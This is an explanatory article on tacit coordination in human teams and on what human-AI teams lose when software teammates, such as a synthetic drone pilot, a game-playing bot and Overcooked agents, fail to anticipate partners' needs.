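# Tacit coordination in human teams and what human-AI teams lose without it

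## What is tacit coordination, and what does it do for a team?

Tacit coordination is how team members fit their work together by anticipating one another, without discussion or instructions. Researchers usually call it implicit coordination. Psychologists have described it in surgical teams, flight crews, fire brigades and football sides, where people hand things over before anyone asks and learn the group's unwritten habits. Some teams now include software agents built with artificial intelligence (AI). Since the 2010s, researchers have studied how much of this mutual adjustment such agents can supply and what a team loses where they do not.

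In *Recapturing the History of Surgical Practice Through Simulation-based Re-enactment*, Kneebone and Woods (2014), a surgeon and a historian, describe reuniting retired British surgical teams to re-enact a gall bladder removal in the style of the early 1980s. The teams operated on a mannequin containing a pig's liver and gall bladder. The surgeon, anaesthetist and theatre sister (the nurse in charge of the instruments) in each team had worked together for decades. The sister would glance at the wound, pick up an instrument the surgeon had not yet asked for, and hold it ready for up to two minutes. Sometimes she had several ready. When the surgeon began a request and tailed off before naming the instrument, she supplied the name or the instrument itself. Team members noticed that they had been anticipating one another only when they watched the video afterwards, and they had not mentioned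 it in the interviews before the operation.

To have the instrument ready, the sister had to know the steps of the operation, recognise from the look of the wound which step came next, and know this particular surgeon. Mathenge, an eye surgeon, writes in *The importance of the perioperative nurse* (2020) that theatre nurses often have to anticipate the needs of several surgeons with different preferences and levels of skill. For this exchange, the surgeon needed to know less than the sister, but his knowledge was just as necessary. He could not have left his sentence unfinished without knowing that she was watching and understood the operation.

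Scrub nurses need to pay attention to the current operation as well as draw on what they know from past ones. In *Nurse–surgeon object transfer*, Korkiakangas, Weldon and colleagues (2014) observed 20 operations in a British teaching hospital. Passing an instrument took less than a second when the nurse stood close and followed the surgeon's movements, and longer when the nurse stood further back and did not follow them. A surgeon working through a microscope has little attention left for the nurse. In *Seize the moment*, Afkari and Bednarik (2023) found that scrub nurses in these operations use several methods of their own to keep track of the surgery and anticipate what comes next.

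### Tacit and explicit coordination

The standard definition of tacit coordination comes from the theory that Ramón Rico and colleagues set out in *Team Implicit Coordination Processes* (2008). It has two components, anticipation and dynamic adjustment. Anticipation is forming expectations about the task and about what colleagues will do and need. Dynamic adjustment is the action members take to continuously adapt to one another. Researchers still use this division, for example in *Measuring Implicit Spatial Coordination in Teams* (2025). Tacit coordination requires both components, as when a nurse foresees the need for a clamp and reaches for it before anyone asks.

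*Coordination Processes in Work Teams* (Rico, Sánchez-Manzanares and colleagues, 2011) lists four kinds of behaviour that show tacit coordination: team members give colleagues relevant information or feedback without being asked, take over part of a colleague's workload on their own initiative, monitor the progress of the work and how others are doing, and adapt their behaviour to what others expect of them. In the review's example, a firefighter unrolling a hose up a staircase sees that the couplings between its lengths could catch on the handrail. Without being asked or discussing it with anyone, the firefighter estimates how much hose the colleagues nearest the fire will need and places the couplings where they cannot jam.

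Explicit coordination, by contrast, uses planning and communication to fit the team's work together. Planning includes agendas, manuals, schedules and written responsibilities, and it suits the stable, predictable parts of a job. Communication, in a formal meeting or in a corridor, lets a team change its plans when something unexpected happens.

Tacit coordination can involve speech, although the usual definitions can suggest otherwise. Rico and colleagues define it as adjustment without direct communication, yet the first behaviour they list is volunteering information, which normally means speaking. This counts as tacit because the speaker worked out the colleague's need without being asked. Team researchers call it pushing information, as opposed to pulling it by asking. The distinction matters for software because a program may answer every question well and still never volunteer anything.

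Most teams combine explicit and tacit coordination. Rico and colleagues expect explicit coordination to dominate while a team prepares, tacit coordination to take over during the work as long as the plan holds, and explicit coordination to return when the team reviews what happened. Bogdanovic, Perry and colleagues (2015) found much the same pattern in *Adaptive coordination in surgical teams*, based on interviews with 33 surgeons and nurses in Swiss hospitals. The staff said that they mostly settle the plan and who does what before the operation. During surgery, everyone judges events against the plan, and the team talks more when there is a complication or an unexpected finding. Explicit coordination thus supplies some of the knowledge that people later use tacitly.

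It is also unclear how much of this knowledge anyone could put into words. Kneebone and Woods contrast two views of tacit knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins sees it as knowledge that people may be unable to verbalise at all. Alberto Cambrosio and Peter Keating also include what people could say but don't, perhaps because it seems trivial or because everyone already knows it. Both kinds are found in an operating theatre. A surgeon who tells a trainee to put a finger in and "do *this*" is demonstrating a movement that is hard to describe, whereas the surgeon's preference for one clamp over another is easy to write down. A team could record such preferences for a new colleague or an AI system, but if much of what it leaves unsaid is like the finger movement, even long written instructions will be insufficient.

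### What the members have to share

Four concepts from psychology describe what makes such adjustment possible. The broadest is the shared mental model, a similar or compatible understanding of the work among team members. *Contextualizing the tone of the operating room in practice* divides this understanding into taskwork, which covers the goal, the progress so far, the next steps and what could go wrong, and teamwork, which covers who the members are, what they can do and what they expect of one another. *Team- and task-related knowledge in shared mental models in operating room teams* defines the model as something each person holds individually, so the team shares it only to the extent that the individual versions agree. Rico and colleagues also distinguish stable understanding from momentary understanding. Footballers, for example, keep a stable understanding of roles and usual strategies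 from match to match, and use it to build a momentary picture of the current game ("our opponent is attacking"). Tacit coordination needs both, and the momentary picture goes out of date quickly.

Team members don't all need to know the same things, and in a team of specialists they can't. Transactive memory is a team's division of knowledge and each member's idea of who knows what. Daniel Wegner, Toni Giuliano and Paula Hertel introduced the concept in 1985. Their definition, quoted in *Transactive Memory Systems* (2013), is the individuals' memories plus the communication between them. Lewis and Herndon (2011) describe it as a shared division of mental labour. New information goes to the person whose field it belongs to, and the others need only remember whom to ask. Psychologists first described this in couples, where one partner might keep track of bills and the other might remember birthdays.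 Wegner and colleagues observed that close couples already have an implicit arrangement of this kind, so nobody has to impose one on them.

Common ground is what partners know and know that they share. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, hold that all collective action depends on it, and that partners have to update it from moment to moment. Their example is two pianists in a duet, who have to play the same piece and match each other's entrances, loudness and tempo as they play. The pianists could not begin without "mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs, and mutual assumptions". If a surgeon and an anaesthetist have each read that the patient takes blood thinners, but neither knows that the other has read it, the fact is not yet mutual knowledge, and one of them should mention it.

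Partners do the updating through grounding, the process of establishing that the listener has understood the speaker. AcaWiki's summary of the chapter *Grounding in communication* lists acknowledgements such as "uh huh" and continued attention among the kinds of evidence a listener can give. When a listener says "mm-hm" or nods while the other person keeps talking, these brief signals are called backchannels. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argue that when a speaker refers to an object, the two partners repair, expand or replace the description until both accept it. They also argue that the listener usually accepts by not objecting and letting the conversation go on. Partners try to keep their joint effort low, so a speaker can risk a short description and rely on the listener to object if it fails.

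### Seven functions

Researchers divide up the work of tacit coordination in different ways. Their accounts of teamwork, conversation and surgical training together yield seven functions.

1. Members anticipate one another's needs. They see what a colleague will require next and provide it, whether that is an object, a piece of information or a pair of hands. When the gel inside the eye comes forward during a cataract operation, in Mathenge's example, the nurse starts preparing for its removal before the surgeon asks.

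2. Members know who knows what. They can take a question straight to the right person, and they notice which news will matter to whom.

3. Listeners signal that they understand. A speaker who hears "mm-hm" can carry on, and one who gets a blank look can explain again before the misunderstanding turns into a mistake.

4. Partners build common ground and a shorthand. After enough work together, a gesture or half a sentence is enough, as with the surgeon who did not finish naming the instrument.

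5. Members infer unwritten norms, the expectations about conduct that a group enforces through its reactions and does not set down as rules. The two teams that Kneebone and Woods filmed performed the same operation under quite different norms. In one, juniors called the surgeon "Prof." and he gave terse orders, while in the other the surgeon chatted with his team and at times seemed to negotiate with the nurse over which instrument to use. A trainee moving between them would have had to notice the difference unaided. The cost of missing such things can be high: Charles Bosk's study of surgical training in the 1970s found that seniors often forgave technical errors more readily than a failure to understand the norms of the group.

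6. The group socializes newcomers. Trainee surgeons begin at the edge of the team and learn its gestures, codes and habits largely "by osmosis", in the words of Kneebone and Woods. The established members adjust as well. Consultants whom Bogdanovic and colleagues studied expect trainees to say aloud what they plan to do next, but less often as the trainees gain experience, so that explicit coordination gives way to tacit.

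7. Colleagues keep up trust, rapport and effort. The retired teams fell back into banter about shared experiences as soon as they had their gowns on. The Swiss interviewees thought that a good climate supported teamwork, and one described it as a colleague's right to speak up on seeing something wrong.

The functions depend on one another. Someone who has never learned a group's norms will misjudge which information is welcome, and someone who does not trust a colleague may hold back a warning. Some functions also apply to a machine more clearly than others. Software has no morale to sustain, so rapport may matter less with an AI partner, or may matter only for its effect on the people. Anticipation is harder to do without, because a colleague who is never offered information has to spend time asking for it, whether a person or an AI holds it.

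### What counts as an AI teammate

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) proposes that software counts as a team member once it has its own role and duties, and it and the other members depend on each other's work. Such software ranges from scripted agents that play a fixed part in a simulated flight or rescue mission to agents built on language models (programs trained on large amounts of text) that read and reply to messages in a team's chat and take on tasks there.

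*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 53 experimental papers and sorts the teams in them into five types, using features such as how much the members depend on one another and how long the team lasts. In one paper, a person and a face-recognition system decided together whom to admit to a building. In another, two people and an AI flew a reconnaissance mission. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over easily between settings so different. The same doubt applies to research on tacit coordination, because a reconnaissance crew has many more occasions to coordinate tacitly than a person checking a face-recognition result.

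*Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams* (Stowers, Brady and colleagues, 2021) identified implicit coordination as the main gap in how machines coordinate with people. Machines could detect some cues, such as facial expressions, but were poor at reading the context that gives a cue its meaning. Language models have improved a lot since then, so this finding is only a starting point for judging current systems.

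Researchers disagree about whether any of these systems should be called a "teammate". The National Academies committee defends the word, arguing that people and animals make good teams, so it need not imply that a member is human or that people give up control. Hughes and Habli are sceptical because they find that current definitions give no clear way to tell an AI teammate from a tool, except that somebody perceives it as a teammate. They also ask what it would mean to share a goal with an AI. The word may also mislead users because, as Stowers and colleagues note, people tend to look for human qualities in capable machines that may have none. The committee warns against designing AI systems with human-like features for a similar reason. Its defence works best if "AI teammate" means only software that does interdependent work alongside people, with no suggestion that it is a person.

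## How do we know that tacit coordination helps human teams, and when does it fail?

How much a team loses when an AI teammate cannot coordinate tacitly depends on how much tacit coordination helps human teams. It seemed indispensable to the retired surgical teams that Kneebone and Woods filmed, but their members were also highly skilled, and skill alone might have made the operations run smoothly. To separate the effects of tacit coordination and skill, researchers have trained some teams to anticipate teammates' needs and compared them with untrained teams. They have also counted how often people volunteer information and measured how similarly teammates understand the work.

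### Training crews to anticipate

The best-known training experiment came from a US Navy programme on decisions under stress. The navy started the programme after incidents such as the cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty described the experiment in *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999). They expected good teams to coordinate explicitly while the workload was light and to shift to tacit coordination as it grew, because requests and replies take time and attention that a busy team cannot spare.

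*Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* (Serfaty, 1996) reports an experiment at two sites with sixty officers in command teams of five. *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) describes the experiment at the Monterey, California, site, where Green was a student and a participant. Each team ran the combat information centre of a simulated cruiser in the Arabian Gulf and had to work out which ships and aircraft were threats. The teams played one low-stress and one high-stress scenario, received training, and then played two more.

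Two of the six teams at Monterey served as a control group. Two others learned to recognise stress, watch their colleagues' workload, offer help and pass on information before anyone asked for it. The last two learned the same things, but each team's leader also regularly summarised how he saw the situation, so his teammates had to report only what differed.

Serfaty reports that the training improved performance, especially under high stress, and that members of the trained teams anticipated one another more. Green also found that the training worked, but he found no conclusive effect of stress level on performance. The experiment therefore supports the training better than it supports the theory that tacit coordination matters most under pressure. Monterey had two control teams, so one unusual team could have changed the comparison there considerably. The training also combined several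 skills, so we can't tell which of them helped. One part of it was explicit coordination. The leader regularly summarized aloud what he thought was going on, which allowed the team to leave more unsaid.

### Counting what people volunteer

Entin and Serfaty also analyzed the teams' messages, because a performance score doesn't show whether a team improved by anticipating each other's needs. They used the anticipation ratio, which is the number of messages that pass on information divided by the number that request it. A team that sends 30 messages with information and 10 requests has a ratio of 3, while a team that sends 15 of each has a ratio of 1. If every request received one answer, the first team volunteered information 20 times and the second never did.

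Researchers calculate the ratio in different ways. *Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication* (Butchibabu et al., 2016) describes it as all communications divided by requests, which would give these two teams scores of 4 and 2. Neither version measures whether the information was useful, so a team could raise its ratio by sending unnecessary messages or by failing to ask questions it should have asked.

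Butchibabu and colleagues studied how much information people volunteered and what it contained. Thirteen teams of four searched virtual rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them to a drop zone. The members sat behind boards and communicated only through preset chat messages. On the medium and hard tasks, the five fastest teams volunteered information at a higher rate and had higher anticipation ratios than the five slowest. On the easiest task, which called for six blue blocks in any order, the two groups volunteered information at similar rates.

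The content of the messages also seemed to matter. On the hardest task, where the blocks had to arrive in a fixed sequence of colours, the fast teams sent more messages about the blocks needed next. On the easiest task, the slow teams sent more reports of where they were or what they were waiting for. The result for the hardest task is fairly weak because its p-value of .039 was above the threshold of .017 that the researchers had set to allow for multiple comparisons. The researchers also sorted the teams by speed only afterwards. This cannot show that volunteering information made teams fast, because quick players may find more blocks to tell their colleagues about.

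People can also coordinate tacitly without sending any messages. *Measuring Implicit Spatial Coordination in Teams* reports an experiment in which 34 teams of two medics and two engineers played an online rescue game without being able to talk. Some victims needed both roles at once. Players could see where their teammates were and had to infer their intentions from their movements. Teams scored higher when the medics and engineers searched different parts of the map with similar thoroughness. Changing the distance between the roles as the task changed seemed to help up to a point and then to hurt, but this result was only marginal. The experiment shows that teams that can't talk differ in how well they coordinate, and that these differences correlate with their scores. It doesn't show whether tacit coordination works better than discussion, because none of the teams could talk.

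### Shared knowledge and performance

Lim and Klein (2006) cite theorists who suggest that people with similar mental models can predict one another's responses when time is short and they have little chance to talk.

*The Influence of Shared Mental Models on Team Process and Performance* (Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues, 2000) tested the idea with 56 pairs of undergraduates who flew missions in a flight-combat simulation. Each student separately judged how closely aspects of the task were related, and did the same for aspects of teamwork. A computer program turned these judgements into networks, and the researchers measured how similar the two partners' networks were. Pairs with more similar networks, whether for the task or for teamwork, later worked together better and performed better.

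Mathieu and colleagues also found that having similar models no longer predicted a pair's performance once they controlled for how well the pair worked together. If the models helped, they did so by improving the pair's teamwork.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, estimate the strength of the relationship. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of team cognition, a term that covers shared mental models and transactive memory. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) repeated the analysis with 128 studies. The figures below are correlations, corrected for measurement error, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. "Teamwork" here means behaviour such as planning, coordinating and monitoring progress.

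| Relationship | DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus | Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Team cognition and teamwork | .43 | .38 |
| Team cognition and performance | .38 | .35 |
| Shared mental models and teamwork | .29 | .32 |
| Shared mental models and performance | .32 | .39 |
| Transactive memory and teamwork | .62 | .44 |
| Transactive memory and performance | .44 | .29 |

A correlation of .38 means that team cognition accounts for about 14 per cent of the differences in performance between teams, which is substantial for a single factor. Part of this remains after allowing for cohesion and teamwork. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that those two factors together explained 11.6 per cent of the variation in performance, and that adding team cognition raised this to 18.4 per cent. It is less certain which kind of team knowledge predicts performance better, because transactive memory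 was the better predictor in results from 2010, but shared mental models were in results from 2017.

Some of these correlations may be too high because of how researchers measured team cognition. Many studies of transactive memory use a questionnaire that asks members how well their team coordinates, as well as who specialises in what. A team that coordinates well will score highly on such a questionnaire almost by definition. In the 2010 analysis, these broad measures correlated with teamwork at .68, compared with .55 for measures of specialisation alone. Team cognition also correlated more strongly with performance ratings by supervisors and others (.44) than with objective results such as simulation scores (.31).

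None of this establishes that shared knowledge causes good performance. In DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's account, people who work together well come to understand one another, and that understanding then guides how they work. They found nearly the same correlation between team cognition and performance in experiments (.35) as in other studies (.36). The experimental result doesn't establish causation either, because an experiment may vary something, such as training, that changes both knowledge and performance. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that vary whether people learn a task together. Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote (1995) taught people to assemble a radio, either alongside their future teammates or separately. The groups that had trained together did better.

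*Conditioning team cognition* (2021), a later meta-analysis, concludes that shared knowledge matters most in teams whose composition, leadership, structure and technology offer few substitutes for it. A team with a capable leader and clear procedures may therefore need less of it.

### Is team cognition something members have, or something they do?

In *Interactive Team Cognition* (2013), Nancy Cooke, a psychologist who has studied simulated drone crews for many years, and her colleagues argue that team cognition is an activity, made up of the team's communication and coordination as they happen. They think researchers should therefore measure it in the whole team, in the setting where the work takes place. Research on shared mental models instead treats team cognition as knowledge in members' heads, which researchers can measure one person at a time and then compare. But two crews could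 give identical answers on a knowledge test and still differ in whether the right person receives a message in time to act on it.

The two views lead to different expectations when a team replaces one member, such as a drone crew's navigator. If team cognition is stored knowledge, a replacement who understands the task and the roles in the same way should restore most of what the crew had. Briefings, manuals and cross-training, in which members learn one another's jobs, would help. If team cognition lies in the interaction, a replacement with exactly the same knowledge could still disrupt the crew by sending messages slightly late or to the wrong person, and the whole crew would have to practise together to find a new rhythm. Having to rework its habits may also make the crew more flexible.

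Cooke and two colleagues found some support for this last possibility in *Team coordination dynamics* (2010), which compared how intact drone crews and crews whose membership had changed handled unexpected "roadblocks". The mixed crews coordinated more stably and adapted better, although they had not worked together for long. But their members had already learned the task, so we can't infer much from this result about replacing an experienced colleague with a complete novice, or with software that communicates differently from a person. Researchers later examined the software case by giving crews a synthetic pilot.

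Familiarity does seem to help in other settings. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Barbara Kanki and Clayton Foushee in which having flown together before helped flight crews communicate well. Perhaps crews who know each other do better than new crews when events follow the usual pattern, but worse when their routines no longer fit.

If practice in interacting matters, trainers can provide it deliberately. *Training adaptive teams* (2010), by the same research group, compared cross-training with "perturbation training", which disrupts a crew's usual exchanges so that its members have to find other ways to coordinate. The group recommends perturbation training because crews can transfer the experience to new situations.

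The two views are fairly easy to reconcile. In the experiment by Mathieu and colleagues, shared knowledge predicted performance only through teamwork, which is consistent with both views. The National Academies committee likewise describes team cognition as shared knowledge plus communication and coordination. A new member therefore needs to learn what the others know, but that may not be enough.

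### When everyone assumes that the others know

Tacit coordination relies on people judging correctly what their colleagues know and need. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 that groups can go badly wrong when that judgement fails. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. In some groups, every member received all the information. In others, the researchers divided it so that no member alone could see which candidate was best, an arrangement psychologists call a hidden profile.

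In a simplified example of a hidden profile, candidate A has eight good points and candidate B has four. Each of the group's four members learns all of B's good points but only two of A's, a different two for each member, so B appears to lead by four to two. If the members pool what they know, A leads by eight to four. More than 80 per cent of the fully informed groups chose the best candidate. Fewer than a quarter of the groups with a hidden profile did, even though the members of each group together had all the information they needed.

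Probability explains part of the failure. Stasser and Titus later pointed out that a fact known to everyone has more chances to come up. Suppose each member of a four-person group has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows. A fact that only one person knows then has a 30 per cent chance of coming up. A fact that all four know has about a 76 per cent chance, because the chance that nobody mentions it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. The discussion therefore fills up with things everybody already knew. It may also feel like a good discussion, since the members keep confirming what the others believe.

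The anticipation ratio would not detect this problem, because a group can volunteer plenty of information, make few requests and still leave out the decisive facts. Nobody asks the members who have those facts for them, because nobody else knows they exist. Grote and Kozlowski (2023), in *Teamwork doesn't just happen*, report a correlation of .42 between information sharing and team performance, and their definition of sharing includes both information that only one member has and information that everyone knows.

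One remedy is to tell the group who knows about what. Stasser, Dennis Stewart and Gwen Wittenbaum found in 1995 that groups solving a murder mystery discussed more of their unshared information when the experimenter had announced which member was the expert on which suspect. Unlike a close couple, a committee that has just met has not had time to learn tacitly who knows what.

### Saying it aloud in the operating theatre

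Surgical teams are very skilled at tacit coordination, but many now also use a checklist. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items and requires the team to pause three times: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the theatre. Team members confirm the patient's identity and the planned operation, introduce themselves by name and role, and discuss what might go wrong. Saying a risk aloud makes it common ground, even if everyone has already read about it in the patient's notes.

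In a 2009 study, Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues followed patients in eight hospitals around the world before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and major complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent. Because the study had no control group, other improvements in the same period could have contributed. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) addressed this problem by introducing the checklist to different surgical specialties in random order in two Norwegian hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths also fell, but by an amount that chance could explain.

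A much larger study found little benefit. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and complications hardly changed. The results were compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death to a very slight rise, which rules out a halving of deaths like the one in the eight-hospital study.

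Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement. The hospitals may also have used the checklist differently. They reported completing it in almost every operation, but staff can tick a box without stopping to talk. An explicit procedure depends on the team's unwritten norms, including whether the surgeon treats the pause as worthwhile and whether a nurse feels able to interrupt.

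Tacit coordination is therefore not always better. It helps most when colleagues can see what is needed and have little time to discuss it, as when a nurse hands over a clamp. Saying things explicitly is safer when one person holds a fact that nobody else would know to ask about, or when a forgotten step could do serious harm and takes only seconds to check. Many jobs involve both situations within the same hour. David (2026) notes that researchers still do not know when during an event teams benefit most from close, detailed exchanges and when looser updates are enough.

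## What happened when an AI took a human's place in a team?

To find out what a team loses with an AI teammate, researchers have replaced one team member with software and kept the task the same. Nancy Cooke's group did this with the simulated drone crews on which it based its theory of interactive team cognition. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) compared crews whose pilot was a novice, an expert or a computer program.

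### A drone crew with a synthetic pilot

The crew's job is to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route and knows the limits on speed and altitude at each target. The pilot flies the drone, and the photographer sets the camera and takes the picture. They communicate only by text chat, and every target requires the same exchange. The navigator tells the pilot about the target, the pilot and the photographer agree on a speed and altitude that suit the camera, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good.

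Thirty crews each flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. In ten crews, the pilot was an inexperienced recruit, like the other two members. In another ten, the program flew the drone. In the last ten, the pilot was an experimenter with a script for requesting information and passing it on at the right moment.

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory built the program with ACT-R, not a language model. ACT-R is a framework for simulating human thought that reproduces people's delays and lapses of memory. Myers (2016), in *Maintaining Team Training Efficacy with Autonomous Synthetic Teammates*, explains that the researchers wanted a stand-in for people missing from team training, and that trainees who practise with a flawless partner will expect flawless partners in the field. The program read messages one word at a time and moved a mouse pointer to work the same controls as a human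 pilot. It wrote messages by filling one or two gaps in stored templates. Building it took more than ten years and cost millions of dollars.

The table gives average results from Cooke and colleagues. The first three rows are scores out of 1,000.

| | Program | Novice | Expert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
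| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates sent | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Crews with the program had about the same mission scores as crews with a novice, and chance could explain the 44-point gap. But crews with the program took longer to get a good photograph once they had reached a target. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) reports the same comparison and concludes that such programs need to improve before they interact well with a team. Myers is more favourable and thinks the program could fill an empty seat in training, because navigators and photographers scored about as well with it as with a novice pilot. However, the experiment had only ten crews of each kind, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and a novice on the first day is a low standard for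 comparison.

In 120 earlier test runs with simple software agents as crewmates, the program averaged 889, more than either the novices or the expert scored. With human crewmates it averaged 608, and its scores varied about three times as much as the novices' did. The exact average with humans is uncertain because technical trouble stopped the program from interacting with the crew in four missions, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores statistically. Still, the test runs were a poor guide to how the program would do in a human crew.

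### How a pilot can do its own job and leave the crew short of information

The pilot's own score counts alarms, warnings, route mistakes and course deviations. It doesn't depend on keeping colleagues informed, so a pilot could in principle score 1,000 without volunteering any information.

Suppose the navigator reports that the next target allows any altitude between 1,000 and 2,000 feet. The pilot flies at 1,200 feet, but the photographer's camera settings call for 1,800. A pilot who thought ahead would bring this up on the way. Otherwise, the photographer has to ask for a climb on arrival and wait for the altitude to settle before taking a good picture. The crew loses time over the target even though the pilot stayed within the limits and answered the only request it received. The efficiency score in the table reflects this kind of delay.

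Several features of the program made such delays likely. It used the same central processor to read messages and fly the drone, so it could not do both at once. Its rules about conversational obligations, such as answering questions, helped it more with replying than with anticipating what a teammate would need. Before the experiment, Cooke and colleagues predicted that it would time its messages badly, give teammates little support and fail to adjust to differences between them.

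The messages partly support this. Crews with the program sent the fewest status updates and repeated their requests most often. Cooke and colleagues describe these crews as pulling information more than pushing it, but the counts fit that description poorly. Crews with a novice pilot asked about one another's status 14.2 times in the first mission and 7.4 times in the last, and crews with the expert went from 17.9 to 12.7. Crews with the program asked 5.5 times in the first and 5.8 times in the last. They seem to have both pushed and pulled less information, which the anticipation ratio can miss. Cooke and colleagues also say that tacit coordination did not seem to be developing in these crews, which is more convincing. Questions became rarer with practice in the other crews, as one would expect if people were learning what their colleagues needed to know, but not in crews with the program.

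The program also changed how people wrote. It could not connect details spread over several messages, so the researchers told all 30 crews to put everything about a target into one message. *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* (Bibyk, Blaha and Myers, 2021) compared these crews' messages with those from two earlier experiments in which crews could phrase things as they liked. Each earlier crew tended to settle on its own order for speed, altitude and radius. The earlier crews also often left out limits that did not apply and trusted their teammates to infer this. Crews under the new instructions varied the order less than they naturally would and were more likely to state every limit, including those that did not apply.

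These crews had less chance to develop a shorthand, and the table doesn't show how much that hurt their performance. Crews with human pilots followed the same instructions, so the program's limitations may have held them back too. Bibyk and colleagues suggest that the earlier text-chat crews may have done better than some of the later ones partly because they were free to settle on a routine.

The expert's crews suggest how much a pilot who anticipates can help a team, although not all of their lead can be attributed to communication, because the expert was also better at flying. The navigators and photographers in these crews were novices with no special training in teamwork, yet observers rated their crews' teamwork almost one point higher than that of the others. Cooke and colleagues think that a pilot who asks for and shares information at the right time implicitly trains the rest of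 the crew, and they suggest building a program that does the same.

### When something unexpected happened

The researchers also interrupted the missions with "roadblocks", such as a new target appearing during the flight. The odds of overcoming a roadblock were about four times as high for crews with the expert as for crews with a novice, and about seven times as high as for crews with the program. The program's crews overcame somewhat fewer roadblocks than the novices' crews, but the difference was not statistically significant.

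The review *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* summarises the aviation research more negatively. It reports that crews which include software score significantly lower than all-human crews on coordinated awareness of a changing situation, and attributes this to agents' failure to anticipate. It adds that such crews struggle to reorganise when they meet a new problem. In the experiment by Cooke and colleagues, however, the crews with software scored significantly lower only than the expert-led crews. Human novice pilots, who had little idea what their colleagues needed, did not do significantly better than the program.

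The four missions in which the program stopped interacting were unplanned emergencies. The program did not respond even when the crew sent it clear, timely messages. A human pilot who got stuck could have told the others, who might then have worked around the problem.

### A better player and a worse team

The synthetic pilot flew worse than a novice, which might explain some of its crews' difficulties. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Bruce Kogut and Patryk Perkowski avoided this problem in *Super Mario Meets AI* (2025) by using an automated player that was better than almost all the human players. Teams had one minute to collect the ingredients for a recipe in a Super Mario game on the Nintendo Switch. In some teams, this automated player, which was built into the game, took a person's place.

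According to Columbia Business School, where Kogut teaches, team performance fell when the automated player joined, and each remaining person became less productive. They were worse at anticipating their teammates' movements and bumped into them more often. An able new player should have raised the team's total, so the loss of coordination must have lowered it by more than the player's skill added. Players hardly have time in a one-minute game to discuss who goes where, so they depend on reading one another's movements.

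The automated player significantly reduced the performance of teams of low and medium skill, but highly skilled teams did no worse with it. The researchers think the highly skilled teams had routines into which they could fit it more easily. Good players may also need less attention for their own game and so have more to spare for watching an unfamiliar teammate.

People at every level of skill disliked playing with the software, even when it played better than they did and earned them a larger bonus. They reported little trust in it and were more suspicious of it after playing than before. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski warn that automation may damage motivation and that people may make less effort alongside a capable machine. Lower individual output is weak evidence of this, because players who keep colliding with others will collect fewer ingredients however hard they try.

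Adding AI doesn't always make a team worse. *Who/What Is My Teammate?* reports that teams combining people and AI outscored all-human teams in a simulated emergency-response task. The effect may depend on the task. An automated player that runs across a small kitchen gets in people's way if they can't predict its path, but in other work a capable agent may be able to do its share without anyone needing to predict its next move.

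### Agents that learned with copies of themselves

Another cooking game, Overcooked, has become the standard test of whether an agent can coordinate with a partner it has never met. Two players share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and serve the soup. Both receive the same reward for each soup served.

The simplest way to train an agent for this game is self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, explain that this often produces brittle conventions. Two copies might come to leave onions at the left end of a counter and dishes at the right. The arrangement works because each copy behaves as the other's training has led it to expect, which gives them something like a complete shared mental model. A human partner doesn't share that model, and if they leave an onion at the right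 end, the agent may not respond at all.

Researchers have tried to solve this by training agents with many different simulated partners. Such agents earn high scores with people, which their developers have taken as evidence of cooperation. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, doubt that inference. In many kitchens one player can make the soup alone, so a hard-working human can earn a good score for the team while the agent contributes little.

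They therefore measured how much the players relied on each other's actions. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before a player can do it, and effects, the facts that it makes true. Two actions by different players are interdependent when the effects of the earlier one are among the preconditions of the later one. For example, one player has to put an onion on the counter before the partner can pick it up from there. The pair of actions counts as "constructive" only if the onion ends up in a finished soup and the players are not just handing it back and forth.

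Biswas and colleagues paired leading agents with human participants and with computer models of human players. Interdependence was consistently low, and teams with higher scores were not necessarily more interdependent. When a partner tried to cooperate, for example by setting down an onion for the agent to collect, the agent often failed to respond.

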